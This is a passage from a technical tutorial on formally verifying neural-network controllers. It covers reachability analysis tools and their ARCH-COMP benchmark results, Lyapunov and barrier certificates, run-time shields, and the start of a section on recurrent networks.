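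A simulated run is an approximate calculation, so a run that barely enters the unsafe set may do so only because of numerical error. Before reporting a violation, the tool CORA therefore repeats the violating run with reachability analysis, starting from the same single point. If the search finds no violation, the engineer has learned only that violations are not easy to find.

### From the starting set to a verdict

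The tool then works through the horizon one control period at a time:

1. It bounds the network's output over the current set of states, for instance with CROWN.
2. It moves the set forward through the environment model while holding the action constant. It also computes a set that covers every moment in between, because a car can crash between two decisions.
3. It compares this set with the unsafe set, and then starts the next period from the states at the end of this one.

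The tool has proved safety if none of these over-approximations overlaps the unsafe set at any moment up to the horizon. If one does, the answer is "unknown", as it is for a single evaluation. The engineer can then split the starting set or describe the sets more precisely, and run the analysis again.

If an over-approximation lies entirely inside the unsafe set, every run is unsafe, which proves a violation. Marzari and colleagues define a violation this way when they describe reachability for single decisions. This definition is too narrow, because a controller that fails from one starting state in a million also violates its specification.

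For a requirement to reach a goal, the whole over-approximation must lie inside the goal set, since any part outside it might contain a run that misses the goal.

### Why a stable system can appear to blow up

The most common reason for an "unknown" result is that the computed sets grow much faster than the real ones. For example, if a state *x* updates to *x*′ = *x* + *u* and the network computes *u* = −0.5*x*, the state halves at every step. A system that starts in [−1, 1] is therefore within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

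Suppose the tool bounds the network on its own and passes on only the resulting interval. For *x* in [−1, 1], *u* lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1.5]. Reaching the upper end would require *x* = 1 and *u* = 0.5 together, but the network outputs −0.5 when *x* is 1. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way inside a network, but here the loss recurs at every control step. Each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.5, so after ten steps the interval is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, times as wide as it was at the start, and about 59,000 times as wide as the true set.

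A better network verifier would not help, because the interval for *u* was already exact. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces does help, but each piece still grows by a factor of 57.7 while its centre moves towards zero. It therefore takes 58 pieces just to keep the final bound within [−1, 1], the range the system started in. A system with four such dimensions would need 58⁴ pieces, about 11 million.

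Keeping *u* as a function of *x* fixes this. Then *x*′ = *x* − 0.5*x* = 0.5*x*, and the interval halves at each step, as it should. Real networks are not exactly linear, but linear relaxation can bound how far they deviate from a linear function. If it shows that *u* is always within 0.01 of −0.5*x*, then *x*′ is within 0.01 of 0.5*x*. After ten steps, the bound is 0.021 without splitting.

A related loss, the wrapping effect, comes from the shape of the sets. Suppose the state has two coordinates and rotates by 45° around the origin at every step. A square with its sides along the axes stands on a corner after one step, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide as the original square. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but a tool that draws a new box around the previous one's image at each step ends up with a box 16 times as wide.

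### Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

Reachability tools avoid much of this growth by using shapes that record how the coordinates depend on each other. A zonotope is a centre *c* plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1:

*c* + α₁*g*₁ + α₂*g*₂ + … + αₘ*g*ₘ

In the halving example, the state is *x* = α₁ and the network's output is −0.5α₁ + 0.01α₂, where α₂ stands for the relaxation error. Both contain the same α₁, so adding them gives 0.5α₁ + 0.01α₂, which is tight. Zonotopes also remove the wrapping in the rotation example, because rotating a zonotope only requires rotating its centre and vectors.

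However, every relaxed neuron adds a new unknown, so a network with 100 such neurons adds 5,000 over 50 decisions. Tools keep the number manageable by replacing many small terms with a box, which brings back some of the looseness.

Zonotopes are always convex, so they fit curved sets badly. If *y* = *x*² and *x* runs from −1 to 1, the points (*x*, *y*) form a curve through (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any convex set containing this curve also contains (0, 1), where *y* is too high by 1, the full height of the curve. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the unknowns, so it can describe the curve exactly as (α, α²). CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, partly because many of the operations it needs on them run in polynomial time.

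A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that contains the error. For example, if a quantity decays according to *ẋ* = −*x*, its exact value after 0.1 s is *x*₀e^(−0.1). A Taylor model of second order in time writes this as 0.905*x*₀ plus an error of at most 0.0002 for *x*₀ between −1 and 1. Higher orders reduce the error but take longer to compute. Taylor models suit the environment model, which usually consists of smooth differential equations.

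JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the environment and zonotopes for the network. The α,β-CROWN researchers are developing CROWN-Reach, which inserts CROWN's linear bounds into Taylor models, so the action remains a function of the state.

Another way to preserve the dependency is to treat several steps as one problem. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write the network and the environment model for a block of up to ten consecutive steps as a single optimisation problem, with a yes-or-no variable for the phase of each unstable ReLU. They then maximise and minimise each coordinate at the end of the block. Nothing is lost between steps within a block, but each added step makes the problem harder to solve.

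### Meeting in the middle

The last forward sets are often the loosest because errors accumulate over the horizon. FABRIC replaces the last few forward steps with a backward analysis from the unsafe set or the goal.

Backward analysis has to distinguish states that may reach a target from states that must reach it. The second vehicle in the lane example followed *x*′ = 0.9*x* + *e*, with *e* at most 0.05 m either way. Suppose its goal is to be within 0.5 m of the centre after one more step. From an offset of 0.6 m it may succeed, since its next offset will be between 0.49 and 0.59 m. It is certain to succeed only if its offset is already at most 0.5 m.

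To prove that a system avoids the unsafe set, Akinwande and colleagues compute forward sets for most of the horizon and, for the remaining steps, an over-approximation of the states that may reach the unsafe set. The system is safe if every forward set misses the unsafe set and the last one also misses this over-approximation. To prove that the system reaches a goal, they need the last forward set to lie inside the set of states that must reach the goal. This backward set has to be an under-approximation, because wrongly including a state would make the proof unsound. They find one by proposing a box and checking with forward analysis that every state in it reaches the goal.

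The benefit depends on the problem. For the largest controller of a simplified car, forward analysis alone took 2,928 s, while FABRIC took 385 s for the goal and 409 s for the unsafe set. Since one forward run answers both questions, it should be compared with FABRIC's total of 794 s, which gives a speed-up of 3.7. On a six-dimensional attitude-control problem, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis for the two questions together. On an easy problem with a sliding cart, it took 17 to 26 s, compared with 2 or 3 s for forward analysis. The researchers chose by hand where the two analyses meet and leave automating this choice to future work. Their model also moves in discrete steps, so the proofs don't cover the moments between steps.

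### What the tools could prove in 2026

The ARCH-COMP networks are tiny by the standards of single-evaluation verification. None has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and no controller has more than 12 inputs. All four tools proved the cruise controller safe in about 3 s or less. Other benchmarks separated them, although they ran on the same machine:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
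|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |

The quadrotor has to climb to a given height and stay there. CROWN-Reach proved this by dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while CORA was about a hundred times faster. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the starting set a hundredfold in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of its volume. But CORA failed on a double pendulum problem that both of the other tools solved.

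The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for a robot that has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle. The developers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning and the second on whole sets of states instead of single points, so that it would behave similarly across each set. CORA verified the second controller 181 times faster than the first, and CROWN-Reach verified it six times faster. The comparison uses only one network for each training method, so part of the difference could come from the random seed. Still, the second controller was easier to verify for every tool that attempted both, which suggests that training for verifiability can matter more than the choice of tool.

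Nobody solved the docking problem, where a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the sets it computed grew rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit. The starting set probably adds to it. At the corner of that set nearest the target, the fastest allowed spacecraft moves at 0.396 m/s when the limit is 0.403 m/s, so even a slightly loose bound crosses the limit. JuliaReach found a proof for a version with half the range of starting velocities.

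CORA's result on CartPole, where a network moves a cart to balance a pole, needs a similar qualification. CORA proved the requirement only after reducing the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, or 2.6% of its volume. The network acts every 0.02 s for 10 s, so errors can accumulate over 500 decisions.

Progress has been slow. The 12 benchmarks are the same as in 2025, and the verdicts have hardly changed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists five tools, but NNV has since dropped out, leaving four in 2026. The main improvement came from JuliaReach, whose developers rewrote its Taylor-model code and cut the time for the double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

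### When the model changes the verdict

Some verdicts depend more on how the tool models the problem than on how well it computes. The fourth tool, immrax, cannot yet handle a controller that acts at intervals, so its developers assume that the network updates its action continuously. On a single pendulum, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the sampled controller reaches the required range of angles in time. Under continuous feedback the controller is too slow, and immrax's developers found a starting state from which it misses the deadline. Both answers can be right, because they concern different systems. An engineer whose controller acts every 0.05 s needs the sampled result. (The report also contradicts itself about immrax on the attitude-control benchmark. Its results table marks the requirement as violated, but the text describes it as verified, so that entry is not usable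 as evidence.)

In the aircraft benchmark VerticalCAS, the verdict can depend on how the pilot is assumed to behave. A set of networks advises the pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. The specification requires safety for every choice. None of the three tools with results on this benchmark covered all the choices at once. CORA and CROWN-Reach analysed one case in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and another in which the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 ft/s, both tools returned "verified" in the first case and "violated" in the second, so the specification is false at that speed. JuliaReach analysed only the first case, so its "verified" result applies only to a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration.

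Disturbances raise the same issue. The benchmark with a simplified car includes a small unknown error in the car's acceleration. JuliaReach assumes this error stays constant throughout the run, so its proof doesn't cover an error that varies.

### When the controller has only an estimate of the state

So far we have assumed that the controller receives the exact state. In practice it often receives an estimate from a GPS unit, a filter or another network. Suppose the controller in the halving example receives *x* + *e* instead of *x*, where *e* is between −0.1 and 0.1. It computes *u* = −0.5(*x* + *e*), and the state becomes 0.5*x* − 0.5*e*. The error can shift the state by as much as 0.05 at each step, so after ten steps the state is only guaranteed to be within about 0.101 of zero, rather than 0.001.

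Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, handle such errors with a method that assigns a number to every state. Let *l*(*x*) be the distance from *x* to the unsafe set, counted as negative inside it. The value *V*(*x*, *t*) is the smallest *l* that a run from *x* will encounter between time *t* and the horizon if the estimation errors are as harmful as possible. At the horizon, *V* equals *l*. The method then works backwards in small steps:

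*V*(*x*, *t*) = the smaller of *l*(*x*) and the lowest *V*(*x*′, *t* + Δ*t*) over all allowed errors *e*

Here *x*′ is the state that follows when the controller acts on *x* + *e*. If *V* is positive at the starting state, no sequence of errors within the bound can make the system unsafe before the horizon. When the controller is a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound its actions over all the estimates it might receive, and assume any action within those bounds is possible.

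They computed *V* on a grid of states, which follows curved boundaries well and avoids wrapping. On a small navigation network, the sets of dangerous states that NNV computed were 1.9 times as large as theirs at 0.5 s and 3.2 times as large at 2.5 s. But the size of the grid limits the method to systems with few dimensions. At about 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs a million points, and the 12-dimensional quadrotor would need 10²⁴. The values are also approximate between grid points, so a state where *V* is barely positive should be checked on a finer grid.

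One of their case studies is an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses these estimates to steer. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images and asked how large an error the steering could tolerate, without analyzing the network itself. The aircraft stays on the runway for 20 s if the errors remain within a bound that covers 99.68% of those observed, but it can leave the runway if the bound is widened to cover 99.7%.

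The 99.68% is the share of test images whose error fell within the bound, not the probability of a safe run. The proof does not cover the larger errors, which occurred in roughly one test image in 300. A single large error probably does little harm, because a run becomes unsafe only when errors keep pushing in the wrong direction. On a real runway, in different light, the errors may follow a different distribution. The analysis still helped with design by identifying other steering gains that remain safe at 99.7%.

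Their second case study shows why sampling can't replace the worst-case calculation. A rover drives in the dark, and its position error grows by up to 0.1 m each second. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors for every state on the grid. The estimated danger zone stopped changing after a tenth of the runs, which might have looked like convergence, but it missed many unsafe states. The dangerous runs require errors that add up, and random errors mostly cancel, as they did for the first vehicle in the lane example.

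### Repairing the controller after a violation

A confirmed violation might mean that the model or the requirement is wrong, which is worth checking first. If both are right, the controller has to change. A filter that blocks any action that would make the next state unsafe often acts too late. A car approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so a filter that first acts at 5 m can't prevent the crash. Retraining can correct the earlier decision, but it changes the whole network and may introduce new failures.

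*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses a failed proof to find which decision to change. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and choose one action in each. It runs forward analysis until some set of states would become unsafe at the next step, and then tries other actions there. If none works, it goes back one step at a time, looking for an action after which the system can stay safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver looks for one assignment of actions to cells that resolves them all. The forward analysis then resumes from the earliest step that the changes affect. If the method runs out of earlier steps, it returns "unknown".

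ReachECO was tested on five cruise controllers that had failed verification. Given only the set of unsafe states, and with full braking as the only replacement action, it repaired and verified all five in 19 s on average, changing about 13% of the cells. When it was also given every state from which a crash is unavoidable, the time fell to 2 s and the share of changed cells to about 8%. With the same extra information, ordinary fine-tuning also led to verified controllers, but it changed the action almost everywhere. Without that information, another fine-tuning method produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run.

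ReachECO also verified three controllers for a docking task from ARCH-COMP. This doesn't solve the competition's problem, because ReachECO trained its own controllers with cells that make the analysis easier, and most existing neural controllers don't have these cells. ReachECO then patched an ordinary ReLU network, but the verifier it used could not process the patched network, so there was no proof that the repair worked.

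In a third test, a car controller had no unsafe runs in 1,000 simulations, but the forward analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 s by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the violation was real or only a result of loose bounds, but making a repair this small may be easier than finding out.

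## Proving safety or stability for unlimited time

A reachability proof normally covers only the steps up to its horizon, however many are computed. But if the set for one step lies inside the union of the earlier ones, that union contains every state the system will ever reach, so the proof covers unlimited time. In the lane example, the second vehicle's offset follows *x*′ = 0.9*x* + *e*, with *e* at most 0.05 m either way. If the vehicle starts anywhere within 0.6 m of the centre, it is within 0.59 m after one step, so a single step of analysis proves that it always stays within 0.6 m. If it starts exactly at the centre, it is just as safe, but the sets keep growing, from 0.05 m to 0.095 m to 0.136 m and on towards 0.5 m. None of them fits inside the earlier ones, so the analysis never finishes. It is therefore better to guess a set and check that the system cannot leave it.

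### Why no algorithm settles every case

For a fixed horizon, the safety of a ReLU network with a piecewise-linear environment model is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer. The unrolled loop has finitely many combinations of neuron phases, and a linear program can check each one.

For unlimited time no such algorithm exists, even if the environment model does nothing except return the network's output as the next state. The reason, which researchers worked out in the 1990s, is that such a loop can run any computer program. One way to build it is this:

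- Store a list of zeros and ones in a single number *s* between 0 and 1, written in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one.
- To read the first entry, compute ReLU(4*s* − 2) − ReLU(4*s* − 3). This is 1 if the first digit is 3 and 0 if it is 1.
- To add an entry at the front, divide *s* by 4 and add 1/4 or 3/4. To remove one, multiply by 4 and subtract 1 or 3.
- Use two such lists as the memory to the left and right of the current position, and a few more numbers to record which instruction comes next. This is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

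If the unsafe states are those in which the program has stopped, the loop is safe exactly when the program runs forever. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program runs forever.

The difficulty lies entirely in proving safety, because checking horizons of 1, 2, 3 and more steps will eventually find any violation that exists. No kind of proof that a computer can check covers every safe loop. If one did, an algorithm could decide whether any loop is safe by alternating between searching for violations and trying proofs, but this problem is undecidable.

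The construction needs numbers with unlimited digits, and a little noise would break it, so it isn't evidence that a particular cruise controller is hard to verify. Still, failing to find a proof doesn't mean that a system is unsafe.

### Invariant sets, barrier functions and Lyapunov functions

Let *x*′ be the state one step after *x*. If there are disturbances, each condition below must hold for every *x*′ they allow.

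A set *S* of states is invariant if the next state *x*′ lies in *S* whenever the current state *x* does. A system that starts in an invariant set stays there, so it is safe if the set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones.

A certificate function describes such a set by assigning a number to every state. A barrier function *B* satisfies three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≥ 0 for every starting state
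- *B*(*x*) < 0 for every unsafe state
- *B*(*x*′) ≥ (1 − γ)*B*(*x*) whenever *B*(*x*) ≥ 0, for some fixed γ above 0 and at most 1

The third condition prevents *B* from becoming negative, so the states with *B* ≥ 0 form an invariant set. A small γ also limits how quickly the system can approach the edge of this set.

A Lyapunov function *V* proves that the system converges to a desired resting state *r*, its equilibrium. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use these conditions on an invariant set *S*:

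- *V*(*r*) = 0
- *V*(*x*) > 0 for every other *x* in *S*
- *V*(*x*′) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, for some fixed κ between 0 and 1

With κ = 0.1, *V* falls below 1% of its initial value within 44 steps. The system's region of attraction is the set of all states from which it converges to *r*, and *S* is the part of that region that the proof covers.

Safety and stability are separate claims. A drone that circles a room forever without hitting anything is safe but never settles, while a drone that always returns to its charging point might hit a wall on the way.

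Many reinforcement learning tasks require a policy to reach a goal and avoid danger. A Lyapunov barrier certificate proves that a policy does both. It is a nonnegative function *V* that is at most β on the starting states and above β on the unsafe ones. Wherever *V* is at most β and the system has not reached the goal, *V* must also fall by at least a fixed amount at each step.

For the second vehicle, *V* can be |*x*|, with β = 1 m. Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.9 m of the centre and its goal is to get within 0.6 m. Outside the goal, *V* falls by at least 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.01 m a step, so the vehicle reaches the goal within 30 steps and stays in its lane on the way. Developers can leave a trained policy as it is and train only *V*. If they find no *V* that works, they can retrain the policy as well.

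### How a tighter bound on one step decides the claim

In the lane example, the set |*x*| ≤ *c* is invariant when 0.9*c* + 0.05 ≤ *c*, so *c* must be at least 0.5 m. If a less precise verifier can only prove that the network's error is at most 0.12 m, the condition becomes 0.9*c* + 0.12 ≤ *c*, and the smallest set it can prove invariant extends 1.2 m to either side. The lane extends only 1 m to either side, so the proof fails, even though the vehicle and its real errors have not changed.

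The loose bound is still enough to prove safety for 17 steps when starting from the centre. A proof for unlimited time needs a bound of 0.1 m or less.

The smallest provable *c* is the error bound divided by 0.1, so each extra centimetre in the bound adds 10 cm to *c*. If the loop shrank the offset by only 1% a step, each extra centimetre would add 1 m, and the 0.05 m bound would require a lane extending 5 m to either side.

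The verifier needs the tighter bound only in the last 2.3 cm on each side of the lane. The loose bound is enough for every offset up to 0.977 m. For example, from an offset of 0.97 m, an error of 0.12 m leads to an offset of at most 0.993 m, which is still in the lane. Branch and bound suits this kind of problem because it can verify the middle of the lane in one piece and split only the strips at the edges.

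### Checking a certificate with a network verifier

Each of these conditions covers a single step, so a verifier that handles one evaluation can check them. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how. The engineer writes one function that takes a state *x*, runs the controller and the environment model to get *x*′, and returns *V*(*x*′) − (1 − κ)*V*(*x*). The verifier then tries to prove that the returned value is never positive.

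There is one complication. The verifier accepts a box of inputs, but *S* is usually the region where *V* is below some threshold ρ, and its shape depends on the weights of *V*. Yang and colleagues therefore check the following for every *x* in a box:

*V*(*x*) ≥ ρ, or else *V*(*x*′) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*) and *x*′ is in the box

States with *V*(*x*) ≥ ρ are exempt because the proof does not cover them. The remaining states in the box form *S*. From any state in *S*, the next state is also in the box and has *V* below ρ, so *S* is invariant.

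Earlier methods required *V* to decrease throughout the box and then kept only the largest region *V* < ρ that did not cross the box's edge. Yang and colleagues compare this approach with their own on a system with two coordinates that both shrink by 10% a step, where *V* is the squared distance from the centre. On a square with sides of length 2, the older method proves stability on a disc of area 3.14, while theirs proves it on the whole square, which has area 4. The difference matters more on hard problems, such as a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. There, they could always find violations of the older condition during training, so there was no point in trying to verify it.

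In continuous time, the rate of change of *V* replaces *V*(*x*′). The verifier has to bound the gradient of a network and multiply it by the system's velocity, and linear relaxation gives loose bounds on products. If two quantities both lie between −1 and 1, the relaxation can give a lower bound of −1 for their product at the centre, where the true value is 0. Halving both ranges cuts this error to a quarter, but halving the range of every coordinate in a six-dimensional state splits one piece into 64. The discrete-time condition needs no gradient, although it covers only the moments when steps occur.

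### Training the controller and the certificate together

Engineers rarely have a suitable *V* to start with, so they train one along with the controller. Researchers call the usual procedure a learner-verifier loop, or counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Start with one network for the controller and another for *V*.
2. Search for states that violate the conditions.
3. Add these states to the training data and adjust both networks to remove the violations.
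4. Repeat until the search finds nothing more, then run the verifier. If it finds a violation, go back to step 3.

Yang and colleagues build *V* to be zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, whatever its weights, so training only has to make *V* decrease along the system's trajectories. Earlier researchers ran a slow solver in every round to find violations. Yang and colleagues use a quick gradient search instead and run the verifier only after training.

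The loop has a trivial solution. If *V* is large almost everywhere, hardly any state has *V* < ρ, and the conditions hold because they apply to almost no states. Training therefore also has to reward a large region. Yang and colleagues choose states they want the region to cover and penalise the networks while *V* is too high at those states.

Removing violations one state at a time can also leave networks that behave well but are hard to bound. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train on regions instead. They divide the box into small pieces, compute a verifier's bound on each, and adjust the networks until the bounds show no violation. After each pass through the data, they split the pieces that still fail. For the planar quadrotor, the number of pieces grew from 46,336 to 29 million. By the end, 95.6% of them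 needed no further splitting, and the final verification started from these pieces instead of the original box.

Both methods can prove nothing outside the box that the researchers choose at the start. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, let the box grow. They train *V* to approximate a function described by a theorem of Zubov:

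*W*(*x*) = tanh(*a* × the integral over all future time of ‖*x*(*t*)‖ᵖ)

Here *x*(*t*) is the run that starts at *x*, ‖*x*(*t*)‖ is its distance from the equilibrium, and *a* and *p* are positive constants. *W* is zero at the equilibrium. It approaches 1 at the edge of the region of attraction, because the integral grows without limit there, and it equals 1 outside. So *W* < 1 holds exactly in the region of attraction, while an ordinary Lyapunov function may cover only part of it.

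The first stage samples states both inside and outside the current estimate of the region, and widens the box to include everywhere that converging runs go. The second stage is the counterexample loop. On a cart-pole and a planar quadrotor, the first stage alone gave controllers whose sampled runs all converged, but gradient search still found violations of every certificate. The counterexample loop alone gave controllers whose sampled runs did not all converge.

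### What researchers have proved so far

The table lists the main results. A region's size is its volume, which the researchers estimate by counting points on a grid or in a sample. Volumes can be compared only between results for the same system. Even those comparisons are loose, because the two-stage method works in continuous time and the others work in discrete time.

| System and state dimensions | Method | Size of region | Verification time |
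|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 | Yang and colleagues | 239 | 33 s |
| Pendulum, 2 | Shi and colleagues | 505 | 1.8 s |
| Cart-pole, 4 | Shi and colleagues | 1.35 | 2.7 s |
| Cart-pole, 4 | Two-stage, Li and colleagues | 306 | 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 | Yang and colleagues | 3.29 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 | Shi and colleagues | 54.4 | 49 s |
| Planar quadrotor, 6 | Two-stage, Li and colleagues | 6.6 million | convergence not proved |
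| Quadrotor with lidar, 8 | Yang and colleagues | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 hours |
| Quadrotor with lidar, 8 | Shi and colleagues | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8 hours |
| 3D quadrotor, 12 | Two-stage, Li and colleagues | 1.2 billion | sampled only |

Shi and colleagues' verification times depend on reusing the pieces from training, which took two hours for the eight-dimensional system. Without those pieces, verification of that system had not finished after 12 hours.

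On the cart-pole, moving the search outwards produced a two-stage region with 19 times the volume of the entire box in which Shi and colleagues searched. The training seed also matters. Li and colleagues ran the branch-and-bound method on the cart-pole with five seeds, and only one run succeeded.

Their own proofs cover systems with at most four dimensions, apart from a partial result for the planar quadrotor. They proved in 58 hours that the quadrotor never leaves the region *V* ≤ 0.2. They only had to check a thin band just outside the region, where *V* is between 0.2 and 0.20001, because a system can't jump across the band in continuous time. This does not prove that the quadrotor converges to a hover.

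For the 12-dimensional quadrotor, more than a million sampled runs all converged, but long gradient searches could often still find violations of the Lyapunov condition. Both can be true because a system can be stable even if a particular *V* fails to prove it. The sampled runs also don't rule out rare cases where the system fails to converge.

Verifiers have become much faster. On a two-dimensional oscillator, α,β-CROWN took 4 seconds, while dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas that many earlier researchers used, took 11 hours.

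### How certificates fail

The proved region may be too small to be useful, but volume is a poor measure of this when the state has many dimensions. The lidar quadrotor's region has a volume of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and the search box has a volume of only about 0.001. The region therefore fills 0.11% of the search box, the same share as a box 43% as wide in each of the eight dimensions. Whether that is enough depends on where the quadrotor will start, so engineers should check that the proved region contains every starting state they expect. If *V* is above ρ at nearly every state they sample, training has probably found the trivial solution.

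Violations often remain close to the equilibrium because *V*(*x*′) and (1 − κ)*V*(*x*) are both almost zero there, and the error in even a slightly loose bound can exceed the difference between them. A simple example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With κ = 0.1, this proves only that *V* eventually settles to about 10⁻⁵ or less, which is good enough for most purposes.

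The two-stage method instead excludes a small region around the equilibrium and proves that every run enters it and stays there. Staying there follows automatically only in continuous time, because in discrete time a state in the region might jump a long way in one step. Engineers working in discrete time therefore have to check separately that it can't.

Violations also remain near the outer edge of the region, as they did in the last 2.3 cm of the lane. A common remedy is to try several values of ρ and verify each from scratch. The verifier in the two-stage method instead shrinks the region whenever it finds a violation, then continues verifying. This is sound because the smaller region contains no new states, so the pieces already verified remain valid. If the region keeps shrinking, the controller probably needs more training.

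A more serious failure is to omit a source of error from the model, because the proof does not reveal the omission. If the lane example left out the error, so that *x*′ = 0.9*x*, then *V* = |*x*| would satisfy every Lyapunov condition across the whole lane, with κ = 0.1. A crosswind that pushes the vehicle 0.12 m to the left at every step would still drive it out of the lane. Yang and colleagues state that their lidar quadrotor has uncertainty only in its initial conditions, so the proof assumes perfect lidar readings and no gusts.

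The tutorial gives a condition that includes a disturbance *w*:

*V*(*x*′) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*) + ψ(*w*)

Here ψ(*w*) measures the size of the disturbance and is at most *v*. The region *V* ≤ ρ is then invariant if *v*/κ ≤ ρ and no next state leaves the box. For the second vehicle, 0.05/0.1 gives the same 0.5 m as before, and 0.12/0.1 gives 1.2 m. This condition guarantees that the system stays in the region but not that it converges, because a persistent disturbance can keep pushing it away.

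Some published certificates were wrong. Yang and colleagues found that the code behind an earlier proof for a six-dimensional aircraft had skipped parts of the box. After they corrected the code, the earlier training method no longer worked on that aircraft. Li and colleagues report that two earlier continuous-time methods did not make the controller output the right action at the target state, so the target was not an equilibrium and the proofs of convergence were unsound. A quick way to detect this error is to start a simulation exactly at the target and see whether the system moves.

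### Correcting actions at run time

A shield is a program that checks each action of a policy before the system carries it out. If the action could take the system out of an invariant set, the shield replaces it with one that keeps the system inside. The guarantee covers the policy and shield together, so the policy can be a network of any size and doesn't have to be verified separately.

The shield needs a set in which a safe action is always available. A control barrier function *B* describes such a set as the states where *B* is at least zero. In continuous time, at least one available action must keep the rate of change of *B* at or above −α(*B*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the set, where *B* is zero, that action keeps *B* from decreasing.

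For a car that is *d* metres from an obstacle, moving at *v* m/s and able to brake at 5 m/s², a suitable function is *B* = *d* − *v*²/10. This is the distance that would remain after braking to a stop. Under full braking, *d* and *v*²/10 shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays constant. At 10 m/s, a shield based on *B* brakes 10 m from the obstacle, early enough to prevent the crash that the one-step filter above could not. In practice, the shield has to brake slightly sooner because it acts only once per control period.

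When no such formula is available, researchers can train a network as *B*, but they must then verify it. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* by bounding the network's gradient, which is a product of one matrix per layer. They put linear bounds on each matrix, relax the products, and split any part of the state space where the bounds are too loose. Their method works with many activation functions besides ReLU, and they report that it handles larger networks than exact solvers can. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a shortcut for systems in which the action enters linearly. In these systems the best action is always at a corner of the allowed range, so the verifier only has to check the corners.

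A valid control barrier function *B* proves that a safe action exists, but not that the policy chooses it. *B* can be valid even if the policy always accelerates towards the obstacle, though such a policy would rely on the shield every time.

A shield can also hide a bad policy. Suppose the first vehicle's network steers 5 cm to the left at every step, and a shield can cancel the movement. The shield does nothing for 20 steps and then holds the vehicle at the edge of its lane for the rest of the trip. The vehicle meets the safety requirement but drives badly. Trying to verify the network would have exposed the drift before deployment. Developers who use a shield should at least record how often it intervenes.

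Shields also need a reliable estimate of the state while the system is running, an accurate environment model, and enough computing time in each control period. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states. They add that learned certificates "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". Verification can still be much easier, because the network for *B* can be far smaller than the policy, and its proof remains valid when developers retrain the policy.

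## Networks with memory or attention, and several agents acting together

The policies discussed so far act on the current state or an estimate of it. Often one observation isn't enough. A single distance reading doesn't show whether the car ahead is braking or pulling away, so a policy that receives only such readings needs a record of earlier ones. A recurrent network keeps this record in a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at every step:

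*h*ₜ = σ(*W*ₓ*x*ₜ + *W*ₕ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*)

Here *x*ₜ is the new observation, *W*ₓ, *W*ₕ and *b* are weights fixed by training, and σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The action depends on *h*ₜ, so the same observation can lead to different actions after different histories. A proof about one decision must therefore cover a set of hidden states as well as a set of observations.

### Three ways to verify a recurrent network

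*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) describes a toy network with one memory unit, *h*ₜ = ReLU(*h*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ), which starts at zero and is also the output. Every input lies between −3 and 3. The property to verify is that the output stays below 16 for five steps.

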